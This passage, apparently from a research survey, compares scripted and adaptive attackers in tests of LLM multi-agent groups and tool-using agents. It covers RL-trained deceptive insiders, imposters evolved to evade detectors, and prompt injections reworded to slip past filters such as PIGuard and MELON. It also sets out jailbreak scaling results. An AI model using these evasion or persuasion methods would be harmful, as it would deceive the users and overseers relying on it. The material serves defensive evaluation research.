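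SAC lowers consensus to 25% even when nobody attacks. Consensus stays slightly above that level with the two scripts, the prompted model and the fine-tuned model, so a tester with only those four insiders would wrongly conclude that SAC, despite hindering the group, makes attacks harmless. Only the insiders trained with reinforcement learning push consensus below 25%. The position-only learner lowers it to 22%, a drop within that learner's spread across seeds, and the fully trained insider lowers it to 13.7%.

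The CP-WBFT filter raises consensus by 26 points when there is no attack and by 9 points under the prompted insider. It does not change consensus under the fully trained insider, the strongest attacker.

Tests with a prompted insider would have led to the same choice of filter as tests with the trained one, since W-MSR performs best against both, but they would have given the wrong size for its benefit. Even the 23.3% figure for the trained insider is probably too high, because Ju and colleagues trained that insider on an undefended group. An insider trained against W-MSR could learn to stay near the middle of the group.

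### Persuasion in debate

The debate study has no rule-based insider. A model writes the arguments in every attack, so the experiment compares weak persuaders with strong ones. The weakest version of Ju and colleagues' own attack is an untrained Qwen3-4B that is given a wrong answer to argue for. It lowered the benign agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 61.0%.

Ju and colleagues then trained this model in three stages and measured accuracy under attack after each. The first stage trained the insider to prefer the more effective argument in pairs for which the imitation model had predicted different effects. Accuracy fell to 57.1%. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 45.4%, and another round of training on paired arguments, this time from debates with the real agents, lowered it to 31.9%. When the insider also drafted eight arguments each round and sent the one with the best predicted effect,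 accuracy fell to 25.4%.

The untrained model therefore caused a drop of about 8 points, compared with 43 for the full attack. Testing this group with an ordinary prompted insider would have revealed less than a fifth of the damage that a model of the same size could do. The extra effort was moderate. An imitation model trained on about 3,000 recorded debates worked as well as one trained on nearly four times as many, and the final training stage used about 3,000 debates with the real group.

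The strongest earlier attack in the comparison is P-RL, a persuader trained by reinforcement learning to change a single listener's mind, which lowered accuracy to 42.8%. It did worse than the new insider partly because the questions were unfamiliar. P-RL had trained on TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, while the new insider had trained on MMLU-Pro. On 50 TruthfulQA questions that neither had seen, with one message per turn, accuracy fell to 28.7% under P-RL and 25.6% under the new insider, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few questions. On medical exam questions, where neither had trained, the new insider was again stronger, with accuracy at 43.9% compared with 56.0% under P-RL. An attacker's strength thus depends partly on the questions it trained on, and a trained attacker from another project may be weaker than its reported results suggest.

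The insider's methods include false derivations, confident assertions and claims that the group has already agreed. In one debate, about the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in Python, a neutral benign agent had answered 10. After the insider wrote out the addition with 12 as the result, the agent agreed with the calculation and switched to 12. These agents run on a small open model and can write only one to three sentences of argument per turn. More capable agents with room to check their work might resist much better, but the experiment doesn't test that.

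Detection rates also depend on the attacker. A monitor model read each finished debate and named a suspect. It identified P-RL in 59% of debates but the new insider in 13%. In debates with no insider, it accused somebody about 20% of the time. A developer who had tested the monitor only against P-RL would have greatly overestimated how well it detects the new insider.

### Training the group to resist

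In debate, the three filters restored part of the lost accuracy. Under the full attack, accuracy was 46.1% with W-MSR, 36.8% with SAC and 32.3% with CP-WBFT. Ju and colleagues got a much better result by training the benign agents.

They ran the insider against the group and collected the situations its benign members had faced. For each one, the benign model wrote several new replies. A reply counted as consistent if it gave the answer the same agent had given at the same point in a debate without an attack, and as swayed if it gave any other answer. They then trained the model on 5,652 pairs of replies to prefer the consistent one. The training never used the correct answers, so it taught agents only to keep the answers they would have given without an attack.

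After this training, accuracy was 71.3% without an attack and 68.8% under the full attack. It was 68.1% against P-RL, although none of the training examples came from P-RL, which is good evidence that the agents learned something more general than how to recognize one insider's style. Accuracy without an attack didn't fall, so the training probably didn't make the agents too resistant to persuasion to benefit from debate.

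The 68.8% may still be too favorable. The insider had learned which arguments worked on the original agents, and it planned with a model that imitated them, so both its training and that model were out of date once the agents changed. A fair second round would require recording debates with the hardened agents, building a new imitation model from those debates and training a new insider. Judging by the first round, this would take a few thousand debates. So far, the result shows only that the hardened group resists two persuaders trained against other targets.

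### Prompt, model and seat

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) placed a language model between one victim agent and the rest of its group to alter the messages the victim receives. The attacking model reads each incoming message, judges how well its previous instruction worked, and writes a new instruction, so the attack adapts as the conversation develops.

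In one test, three agents discussed biology questions, and the attacker tried to make the group submit a coded letter instead of the right one, such as F when the answer was B. With the group running on GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 43.9% of questions when GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the instructions and on 57.9% when GPT-4o wrote them.

The size of this gain is doubtful. In the paper's main results, where GPT-4o runs every agent including the attacker, the same test also has a success rate of 43.9%. The two passages can't both be right unless two runs of the GPT-4o attacker gave very different results. The direction of the effect is more believable, since He, Lin and colleagues found that a stronger attacking model did better in every setting they tried.

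They also kept the model fixed and rewrote its prompt at three levels of persuasiveness. The attacker posed as a security-minded colleague with thin evidence at the lowest level and as a manager announcing a compulsory new procedure at the highest. Success rose from 13.6% to 30.3% and then to 43.9%. This gain of 30 percentage points is about twice the reported gain from the better model. Prompted attackers therefore vary widely in strength, and a report that omits the prompt leaves out one of the main causes of the score.

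The attacker's location had a still larger effect. Success rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker intercepted messages to the third agent to speak instead of the second. In ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company, the attack never worked through the chief executive, but it succeeded on 60% of one set of programming tasks through the programmer. Testing only the chief executive would therefore have missed the vulnerability. He, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two roles to ChatDev's strict limits on what agents may discuss in each phase.

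The experiments include no attacker that sends the victim the same instruction every time. Such a baseline would have been easy to add, and without it nobody can tell how much the tested attacker's reading and rewriting contributed.

### Programmed errors and agents told to err

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, come closer to comparing a scripted agent with one that chooses its own actions. They tested six systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging text, with one faulty agent at a time.

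In the programmed-error method, a program intercepts the faulty agent's messages and replaces a set share of the lines, 20% by default, with wrong ones. GPT-3.5 writes the wrong lines, but a rule sets their number and the type of error, regardless of how other agents respond. In the rewritten-agent method, GPT-3.5 rewrites an agent's instructions so that the agent keeps doing its job while slipping in errors that are hard to notice. The agent then chooses which errors to make.

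| Model behind the system | Drop from programmed errors | Drop from rewritten agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.1 points | 11.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 11.3 points | 18.2 points |

With GPT-3.5, the two methods did about equal harm. The rewritten agent sometimes lost track of its hidden task, particularly when colleagues asked it to correct a mistake, and sometimes it made no errors at all. With GPT-4o, the rewritten agent followed its instructions better and became much more harmful, while the programmed errors did slightly less harm than with GPT-3.5.

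These two tests would lead a developer to different conclusions about upgrading the model. With programmed errors, the new system seems about as robust as the old one, but with the rewritten agent it seems considerably weaker. The results differ because the upgrade strengthens the rewritten agent as well as the other agents, while GPT-3.5 writes the programmed errors before and after the upgrade. The rewritten agent is the better test if an insider in the deployed system would run on the same model as the other agents.

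Programmed errors sometimes improved the results. In one case, the program inserted an error into code that already contained a mistake. A second agent noticed the inserted error and asked for a correction, which fixed both. In debates, an obviously wrong message could also stop the agents from repeating themselves. Huang and colleagues found such improvements in several system-task combinations with programmed errors, but in only one with a rewritten agent.

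More errors don't necessarily make a stronger attack. Three of the six systems did better when the program corrupted 60% of the lines in a message than when it corrupted 40%, because the other agents noticed that something was wrong. Syntax errors did less harm than code that ran but did the wrong thing, such as a loop with the wrong starting point. Scripted faults of this kind imitate an error-prone agent well, but a hostile agent would try to keep its errors plausible.

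The ranking of system designs was again the same for both methods and both models. Systems in which a senior agent compares several answers lost the least, followed by groups of equals and then by chains in which each agent passes work to the next.

Fixed tests can cover more ground than any of these studies. *TAMAS* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents that use tools, has 300 adversarial cases of six types and 100 harmless tasks, and tests ten models in three arrangements of agents. Its Effective Robustness Score combines safety with success at ordinary work, so a group can't do well by refusing everything. Ju and colleagues class its malicious agents as prompted or designed by hand, not trained against the group. *TAMAS* found the systems highly vulnerable, and that finding doesn't depend on having the strongest attacker. The same is true of *Can AI Agents Agree?*, where one Byzantine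 agent was enough to make consensus collapse.

### Imposters that evolve between games

GAMBIT, a chess benchmark, has attackers that improve over time. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro play against a chess engine. On each turn, a second engine proposed four moves of different quality. Each agent analyzed one of them, read the others' analyses, recommended a move and voted. An imposter privately worked out how good its move was, published a false grade and argued for a move that was weak but not bad enough to expose the imposter.

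Ten settings, including the imposter's persona and the way it undermines the leading move, determine its prompt. A search program tries combinations of settings and keeps those that do the most damage while escaping detectors trained on earlier imposters. The resulting benchmark contains 240 strategies. The strategy adapts between rounds of the search, but the prompt stays fixed during a game. The model still writes new messages for each position.

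The score is the engine's evaluation of the final position in hundredths of a pawn, and a positive score means the agents have the better position. Each figure is the median of 20 games.

| Member of the group | Agents not warned | Agents warned of a possible imposter |
|---|---|---|
| No imposter | +198 | +46.5 |
| Weak but honest player | +91 | +64 |
| Imposter with early strategy | −116 | +72 |
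| Imposter with evolved strategy | −284.5 | +145 |

A group of unwarned agents lost 107 points with the weak but honest player, 314 with an early imposter and more than 480 with an evolved one, which is the order one would expect. The weak player resembles a programmed error because it contributes bad analysis without trying to deceive. Testing the group only with such a player would have missed most of the damage from deception.

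Among warned agents, the evolved imposter's median harm was 73 points lower than the early one's. This is less than the 100-point difference that Le Mercier and colleagues treat as meaningful, so the safest reading is that the evolved strategies lost their advantage. The search may have found tricks that work only on unsuspecting agents. An attacker that is much stronger against one version of a system may therefore be no stronger against another.

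When no imposter was present, the warning reduced the group's median score from +198 to +46.5, as honest agents accused each other and occasionally themselves. A test that included only attacked games would have missed this drawback of the defense.

Le Mercier and colleagues also trained detectors to read the discussion without taking part in it. One looked only for telltale word pairs. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of imposters caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. It scored 0.99 on the first 178 strategies but 0.02 on the next 62, which had evolved to avoid detection, so testing it only against fixed imposters would have greatly overstated its robustness.

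A small language model did better on those 62 strategies, with an F1 of about 0.62. When the model could silently expel any agent it judged more likely than not to be the imposter, the group's median score against evolved imposters rose from −284.5 to +262. Le Mercier and colleagues also trained this detector to adjust to a new strategy using 20 labeled examples, which improved its F1 on 43 of the 62 strategies. Ten of the 20 examples must come from the new imposter, so a defender must first identify ten of the imposter's turns by some other means.

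## Experiments on tool-using agents: fixed injections against adaptive attackers

Few experiments compare attackers in multi-agent systems, but several teams have compared them on single agents that use tools. They measured how well each published defense stopped a fixed injection, then attacked the same defenses with text revised by an optimizer, a language model or a person. Much of this work uses *AgentDojo*, the environment of simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts described earlier.

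### How *AgentDojo* builds an attacked case

*AgentDojo* pairs every user task in a suite with every injected task in that suite. Its banking suite has 16 user tasks and 9 injected tasks, which makes 144 attacked cases. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows one case step by step, in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker controls part of the file's text and wants the agent to send money to a different account.

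The standard fixed attack inserts the template described earlier into the bill, written as if it were a message from the user. The benchmark's developers wrote the wording once, and it stays the same even when the attack fails. The wording has been public since 2024, so a developer can build a defense that recognizes it but few other attacks.

### Attacks built for a known defense

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses on 100 cases from InjecAgent, another benchmark for planted instructions. In half of the cases, the attacker tries to make the agent take a directly harmful action, such as a payment, and in the other half, to make it fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Each test starts with the poisoned text already retrieved and covers only the agent's next one or two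 outputs. The study used two agents, both running on small models (Vicuna-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3).

The defenses included three detectors, a warning in the prompt, delimiters around tool results, a repeat of the user's request, a paraphraser and extra training on attacks. Two didn't suit the Llama agent, so Zhan and colleagues tested it with the other six. They kept the benchmark's malicious instruction and added a string to it. They optimized this string with Greedy Coordinate Gradient or a related method, using full access to the weights of the agent and the defense.

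They changed the optimization to suit each defense. Against a detector, the string also had to get the text classified as harmless. One detector blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, so the optimizer had to produce a readable string. Against the paraphraser, they optimized a second string that made the paraphraser reproduce the instruction and the first string intact. These attacks are adaptive and defense-aware, although no attacking model wrote them.

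Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than 50% of cases. Without any defense, the plain instruction succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Adaptive attacks on the defended Llama agent therefore did much better than the plain instruction did on the undefended one. The optimized string must have made the instruction itself more effective, as well as undoing the defense.

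One comparison separates these two effects. Zhan and colleagues tested two of the defenses against strings optimized on the undefended agent. On the Llama agent, these strings succeeded in 22% of cases against the filter for improbable text and 8% against the paraphraser. Strings optimized to get past each defense succeeded in 61% and 54%. Knowledge of the defense accounts for most of the success here, but it probably helps most against defenses like these two, which specifically target garbled strings.

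Even these attacks could have been stronger, because the optimizer targeted only the agent's first action. In the data-theft cases on Vicuna, the average success rate for that first step rose from 48% to 90%, while the rate for the second step rose only from 64% to 75%. The method also needs the model's weights, which an outsider attacking a hosted agent wouldn't have.

Nasr and colleagues tested more defenses, twelve in all, against more kinds of attacker, and matched the attack to each defense. Eight of the defenses protect tool-using agents in *AgentDojo*. The other four protect models without tools, two against jailbreaks and two against injected instructions. The main result, an ASR above 90% for most defenses, therefore combines several kinds of test.

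They used the gradient method on only one defense, a protective prompt tuned against known jailbreaks, where it succeeded in 96% of cases and their reinforcement-learning attacker in 98%. That attacker is a language model without safety training, given the methods section of the defense's paper. In each session, it proposes a text, sees the target's output and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 sessions for each case, training adjusts the attacker's weights towards what worked. The attacker succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and against StruQ, which trains a model to separate data from instructions.

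A trained attacker can get a high score without testing the defense. In the StruQ test, the attacker learned to do this by repeating the target phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### What a fixed score of zero can hide

For the eight *AgentDojo* defenses, Nasr and colleagues used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier injections, producing eight new candidates at a time. The test ran the agent on these candidates, and a second model graded how close each came to the attacker's goal. Successful and varied candidates went into a pool for further rewriting. When the defense was a detector, the search also received its confidence score. The search could make up to 800 queries for each of the 80 test cases.

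The table shows ASR for two of the four models tested. Spotlighting marks text by its source and tells the agent how to treat it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

| Defense | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search |
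|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 0% | 89% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defense. A developer who tested any of these defenses with it would have seen a perfect result that the defense did nothing to produce. The search succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of the cases.

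Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor lowered the search's ASR on GPT-5 Mini by between 19 and 28 points, while PromptGuard made no difference. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defenses add no robustness, which fits their Gemini results but not the 47% figure for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting seems weak rather than useless, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 28 points with 80 cases, although the results of this search vary a lot between runs.

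The search had up to 800 attempts per case, while the fixed attack had one. The extra attempts probably explain part of the difference where the agent samples its answers, because the same text may work on a second try. Retrying the same text can't explain the result for PIGuard, because a classifier gives that text the same score each time and will keep blocking it. The rise from 0% to 71% on Gemini must have come from different wording.

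Knowing how a defense works helped the attacker further. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, an attacker with no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases using the search. When the attacker had the paper and the implementation, it found injections that behave differently in MELON's second run, and ASR rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, but were not told which defense, if any, was in place. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

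The result of 100% is partly due to the number of people involved, since up to several hundred tried each scenario independently, while the search ran once without a restart. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. MELON made each attempt much less likely to succeed, but with so many people trying, some still succeeded. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of successful submissions rose from 28.8% to 43.7%, but this doesn't show that the defense did harm, because different people submitted different texts.

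### Why a change of wording gets through

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, a separate paper from *PIPETTE*, tried to explain the gap. They tested seven defenses that Nasr and colleagues had also attacked, using a set of fixed attacks and a set of six adaptive ones, and kept the highest attack success rate from each set. On Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

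The direction of this result agrees with the other studies, but the size of the gap is doubtful. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, to save money. If those 40 cases are easier to attack than the rest, the fixed attacks would also have scored higher on them. Taking the highest of six results from a small sample also inflates the figure. If six attacks each had a true success rate of 35% on such cases and their results were independent, the highest of their six scores on 40 cases would average about 45%. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have given a much better comparison.

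The paper's explanation of why these defenses fail is more useful than its average result. He et al. argue that the defenses check the retrieved text, or the behavior it provokes, when they should check whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. The attacker controls the text and can keep the same goal while changing whatever the defense inspects. In their examples, one injection got past a filter by phrasing the attacker's request as a noun phrase instead of a command. Another got past a model trained to ignore commands by describing the action as part of a story about work already under way.

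The bill from the banking suite is an example. PIGuard scores each sentence and removes the suspicious ones. It deleted nearly all of the fixed message and left the agent with a harmless fragment, so the attack failed. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker wrote its text as an ordinary invoice with a changed payee. No sentence read like an instruction to an AI system, so PIGuard passed it and the agent paid the attacker.

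This attack worked because the user had told the agent to act on the contents of a file. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much they let outside text determine the agent's action. Against GPT-4o-mini defended by PIGuard, their attacker succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the whole action, 31.1% where the agent had to look up a detail such as the amount, and 54.2% where the outside text determined what to do. The last figure is rough because it comes from only 24 cases across four user tasks. Still, the same defense would look considerably better on a suite full of precisely specified tasks.

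The second failure He and colleagues describe is the overfitting mentioned earlier, in which a model trained on a few attack templates learns to resist only those. Generating the training examples with a strong attacker doesn't necessarily help, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat the first trick that works and may produce thousands of examples of one strategy in slightly different words.

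Their own defense, RETA, addresses both problems. It trains the agent to reason about whether each action follows from the user's task, and rewards the training attacker for using strategies that earlier attacks didn't cover. Under the six adaptive attacks, average ASR was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. These results are promising, but they come from RETA's developers, and the other defenses in these studies also did well in their own developers' tests. An independent attacker who trains against RETA would provide better evidence.

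### When the fixed attack does better

AutoDojo, which Ma and colleagues built on *AgentDojo*, gives its attacker much less help than Nasr and colleagues gave theirs. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a ranked list of earlier injections, guesses what kind of defense might be active, and writes one new injection. It repeats this process for a total of six rounds per target. Its only feedback is the number of attacks that succeeded, and it isn't told which defense is in place. Each injection must also work for several different user requests, since someone who plants text in a hotel review can't know what the next user will ask.

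Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on 389 cases from three suites. The table gives ASR for some of the defenses. PIGuard and ProtectAI delete suspicious sentences, and DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions from tool results. The last three, Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL, restrict the agent's actions. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions, and DRIFT checks it against a plan made from the user's request. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, while a second model without access to tools reads the untrusted text.

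| Defense | GPT-4o-mini, fixed | GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 54.5% | 36.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 14.4% | 26.5% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 9.0% |
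| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard looks better than Progent and DRIFT under the fixed attack but is several times worse than either under AutoDojo. A developer who relied on the fixed attack could therefore have chosen the wrong defense. In the consensus game with insiders, by contrast, most of the models ranked in the same order under a script and a trained attacker.

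Where a defense was weak or absent, the fixed attack often did better, by 16 points on undefended Gemini. One cause is that AutoDojo starts from known attacks, including the fixed one, but must return a newly written injection even if a known one worked better. Ma and colleagues chose this rule to measure what new text adds, but they point out that a real attacker would keep whichever text worked best on each target. The ASR for undefended Gemini is therefore at least 50.4%, and quoting 34.7% as the result of the stronger test would overstate the system's robustness.

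The other cause is that text written to avoid notice can be less persuasive than a blunt command to an agent that obeys commands. Ma and colleagues tested a variation in which they told the attacker why each attempt had failed and gave it PIGuard's internal scores. ASR on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and its injections became less persuasive to the agent. By contrast, extra information had helped the attacker that faced MELON.

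Some published adaptive attacks are much weaker than the fixed template. With the same number of runs as AutoDojo, the best of four earlier methods succeeded in 23.1% of cases on undefended GPT-4o-mini, less than half the template's rate. Two of the four train an attacking model and normally get a larger budget, and with that budget they did better against nearly every defense. Readers can tell little about an attack's strength from the word "adaptive" unless the report also gives the attack's budget and its success rate on the undefended system.

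AutoDojo's budget was small. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, increasing the rounds from six to twelve raised ASR from 28.0% to 30.8%. Letting the attacker see results for each user task separately raised ASR in the travel suite from 8.6% to 15.7%. Nasr and colleagues' search got past PIGuard in 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, but it used far more queries and searched separately for each case. The models and cases differ, so this comparison doesn't give the exact effect of a larger budget, but AutoDojo's results are clearly not an upper limit on ASR.

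### A strong defense or a weak attacker

Progent held up in both tests that included it. A language model writes Progent's list of permitted tool calls from the user's request and can extend the list as the agent reads new material. An ordinary program enforces the list. An injection may cause the agent to attempt a money transfer, but the program will block it if the list doesn't allow it.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attacked Progent on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B. The attack success rate was 25.8% without a defense, 4.2% with Progent under the standard *AgentDojo* attack, and 2.6% with Progent under an attack they wrote for it. The text of their attack presents the attacker's action as routine and already authorized, so that the model in charge of permissions will add it to the list of allowed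 actions. The researchers work for a security company that builds its own tools on this kind of defense.

The drop from 25.8% to 4.2% is good evidence that the defense helps, since the attack and the agent stayed the same. The 2.6% figure is much weaker evidence. Narisetty and colleagues call their attack adaptive because it takes the defense into account, but it is a single handwritten template that doesn't change after a failure. In this report's terms it is a defense-aware script, so the test compares two scripts.

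They also never ran the new template on the undefended agent. If it succeeded in only 5% of cases there, a score of 2.6% with Progent would show very little about how well Progent protects the agent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the template is weak even without the defense, because the softer wording aimed at the permission model may have made the agent less likely to obey. The attacker with access to PIGuard's scores had the same problem.

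The difference between 4.2% and 2.6% rests on very few cases. Each run covered eight user tasks from each of three suites, or 160 attacked cases, with about six successes under the standard attack and four under the new one. The new attack did slightly better than the standard one in the banking suite and worse in Slack. No attack succeeded in the workspace suite, even without a defense, so including it lowered every average without testing Progent. Repeating the study three times gave nearly identical results, but all the repetitions used the same cases, so they don't show whether the results would hold on others.

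AutoDojo provides better evidence for Progent because Ma and colleagues ran their attacker both with and without the defense. On GPT-4o-mini, the attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defense and 7.7% with Progent. It could clearly hijack the undefended agent, so Progent accounts for most of the difference. To save money, however, they developed the attacks with one model managing Progent's permissions and took the final measurements with another. Attacks developed against the configuration used for the final measurements might succeed more often.

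A defense with a low ASR may also stop the agent from doing useful work. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of attacked cases in which the agent finished the user's task from 45.2% to 27.1%. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of ordinary tasks without a defense and 6.7% with Progent. An agent that completes so few tasks gives an attacker few opportunities, so its ASR on AgentDyn isn't a fair measure of protection.

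CaMeL has the best case for real robustness. Neither the fixed attack nor AutoDojo succeeded once against it in the banking and Slack suites on any of the five models. There is reason to expect this to hold against better-written text, because untrusted text can't change the program that CaMeL has already written, and CaMeL checks where the values in each tool call came from. However, CaMeL reduced GPT-4o-mini's success rate on ordinary tasks from 66.7% to 26.3%.

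Nasr and colleagues left defenses of this type out of their search because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Their success against all twelve defenses therefore doesn't show that every kind of defense would fail. However, Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated ways for information to leak through side channels. CaMeL also doesn't try to stop an injection whose only aim is to produce a misleading summary.

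A low attack success rate is almost no evidence that a defense works if the model resists the attack without it. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases and AutoDojo in 1.8%, so adding a defense could barely lower either rate. These rates don't show that Haiku is secure either. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but a search with hundreds of queries did, and none of these studies ran that search on Haiku.

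### What carries over to groups of agents

In their threat model, Narisetty and colleagues class the earlier outputs of other agents as untrusted, along with web pages and tool results. This is the main link between these experiments and multi-agent systems, because an attacker may have influenced the messages an agent reads from other agents. A filter that judges web pages by their wording will have the same weakness when it judges messages. Passing a test with one fixed injection therefore shows very little about how a group of agents would handle the same request in different words.

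Agents in groups may often face the more dangerous case, in which outside text determines an agent's next action. For example, a coordinator might tell a worker to read the researcher's report and do whatever it recommends. If the figures for open-ended requests also hold for groups, filters would protect that worker less well than one with a precise instruction. None of these studies tested this in a group, but the mechanism doesn't depend on whether a stranger or another agent wrote the report.

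Defenses such as Progent and CaMeL may be harder to carry over to groups of agents because they derive an agent's permissions from a trusted request. In a group, that request often comes from another agent. If an attacker has hijacked the sending agent, the receiving agent may derive its permissions from the attacker's instructions. A group would need to track which parts of each message came from the user, through every summary and delegation. Narisetty and colleagues regard this source labeling as poorly specified in the systems they surveyed.

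Relaying a message between agents can also weaken an attack. When one agent summarizes a poisoned page for another, it acts somewhat like the paraphraser in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues. On the Llama agent, strings optimized without accounting for paraphrasing succeeded in 8% of cases, while strings designed to survive it succeeded in 54%. A tester who plants an optimized string from a single-agent study at one end of a chain of agents may therefore get a low score because the string didn't survive the first summary.

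A single-agent success rate isn't enough to predict the rate against a multi-agent system, which also depends on how the agents make decisions and whether they tend to fail together. Suppose an injection hijacks any one agent 28% of the time, and five agents each face it independently. If the group decides by majority vote, the attacker must hijack at least three agents and succeeds about 14% of the time. If any one agent can make the harmful payment alone, the attacker succeeds about 81% of the time. Agents built on the same model that read the same page would tend to fail together, which would bring both figures closer to 28%.

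These tests also lack persuasion over several rounds. The attacker in AutoDojo revises its text between runs, but the planted text can't reply to an objection during a run, whereas an insider in a debate can. The attacker's goal also differs, since *AgentDojo* checks whether the agent took a forbidden action, while an attacker in a debate only needs the others to believe something false. Controls on tool calls don't prevent that, so even CaMeL's results don't indicate how a group of debaters would fare.

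Tests on a single agent also don't vary the attacker's position in a network, because the poisoned text always reaches the one agent under test. In a group, it may reach an agent that the others ignore or the one that writes the final answer. In the experiments with insiders, which agent the attacker controlled could matter more than which model was behind the attack.

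## Experiments that vary the attacking model and its knowledge

Replacing a fixed injection with an adaptive search changes the wording, the feedback and the number of attempts all at once. A cleaner experiment keeps the attack procedure fixed and changes only the language model that runs it. He, Lin and colleagues did this in a group of agents by replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o as the attacker, but the larger comparisons use chat models or single agents with tools.

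### The capability gap in chat jailbreaks

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran more than 600 pairings of 22 attacking models with 29 targets. Each attacker tried to get the target to answer 50 forbidden requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, using four published attack methods, including TAP, with up to 25 attempts per request. For each pairing, they kept the highest ASR among the four methods.

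They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, the question set that Ju and colleagues used for their debates. Averaged over all targets, an attacker's ASR rose roughly in a straight line with its score. For a single target, ASR followed an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the two models. If a and t are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), then:

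gap = logit(a) − logit(t)

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Panfilov and colleagues fitted k and b separately for each target. The median values, excluding a few poorly fitting models, were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, the predicted ASR against a target that scores 62% is 9% for an attacker that scores 40% and 31% for one that scores 62%. An attacker at 85% would reach 80%, although the strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. The same target could therefore look fairly safe or very vulnerable, depending on which model the tester used.

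The curve fitted to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, also predicted ASR fairly well against newer closed models from Google and OpenAI. All of those targets scored higher than every attacker, so this check covers only the lower end of the curve, where attacks mostly fail.

The attack method still matters when the model stays the same. With equal budgets, TAP and a simpler relative called PAIR did better overall than Crescendo, which spreads a request over several turns. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's strong original results to the GPT-4 model that ran it. Differences between published attacks may therefore reflect the models that ran them. The judge inside the attack loop mattered much less. A better judge picked better prompts when only one prompt counted, but it barely changed the result when all 25 counted.

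The models are now old. The attackers came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and none of the closed models served as an attacker. An exam score is also a rough measure of defense. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. The score doesn't account for an attacker's special training either. Such training made Ju and colleagues' insider much more persuasive though its model stayed the same size, and the formula would not have predicted this.

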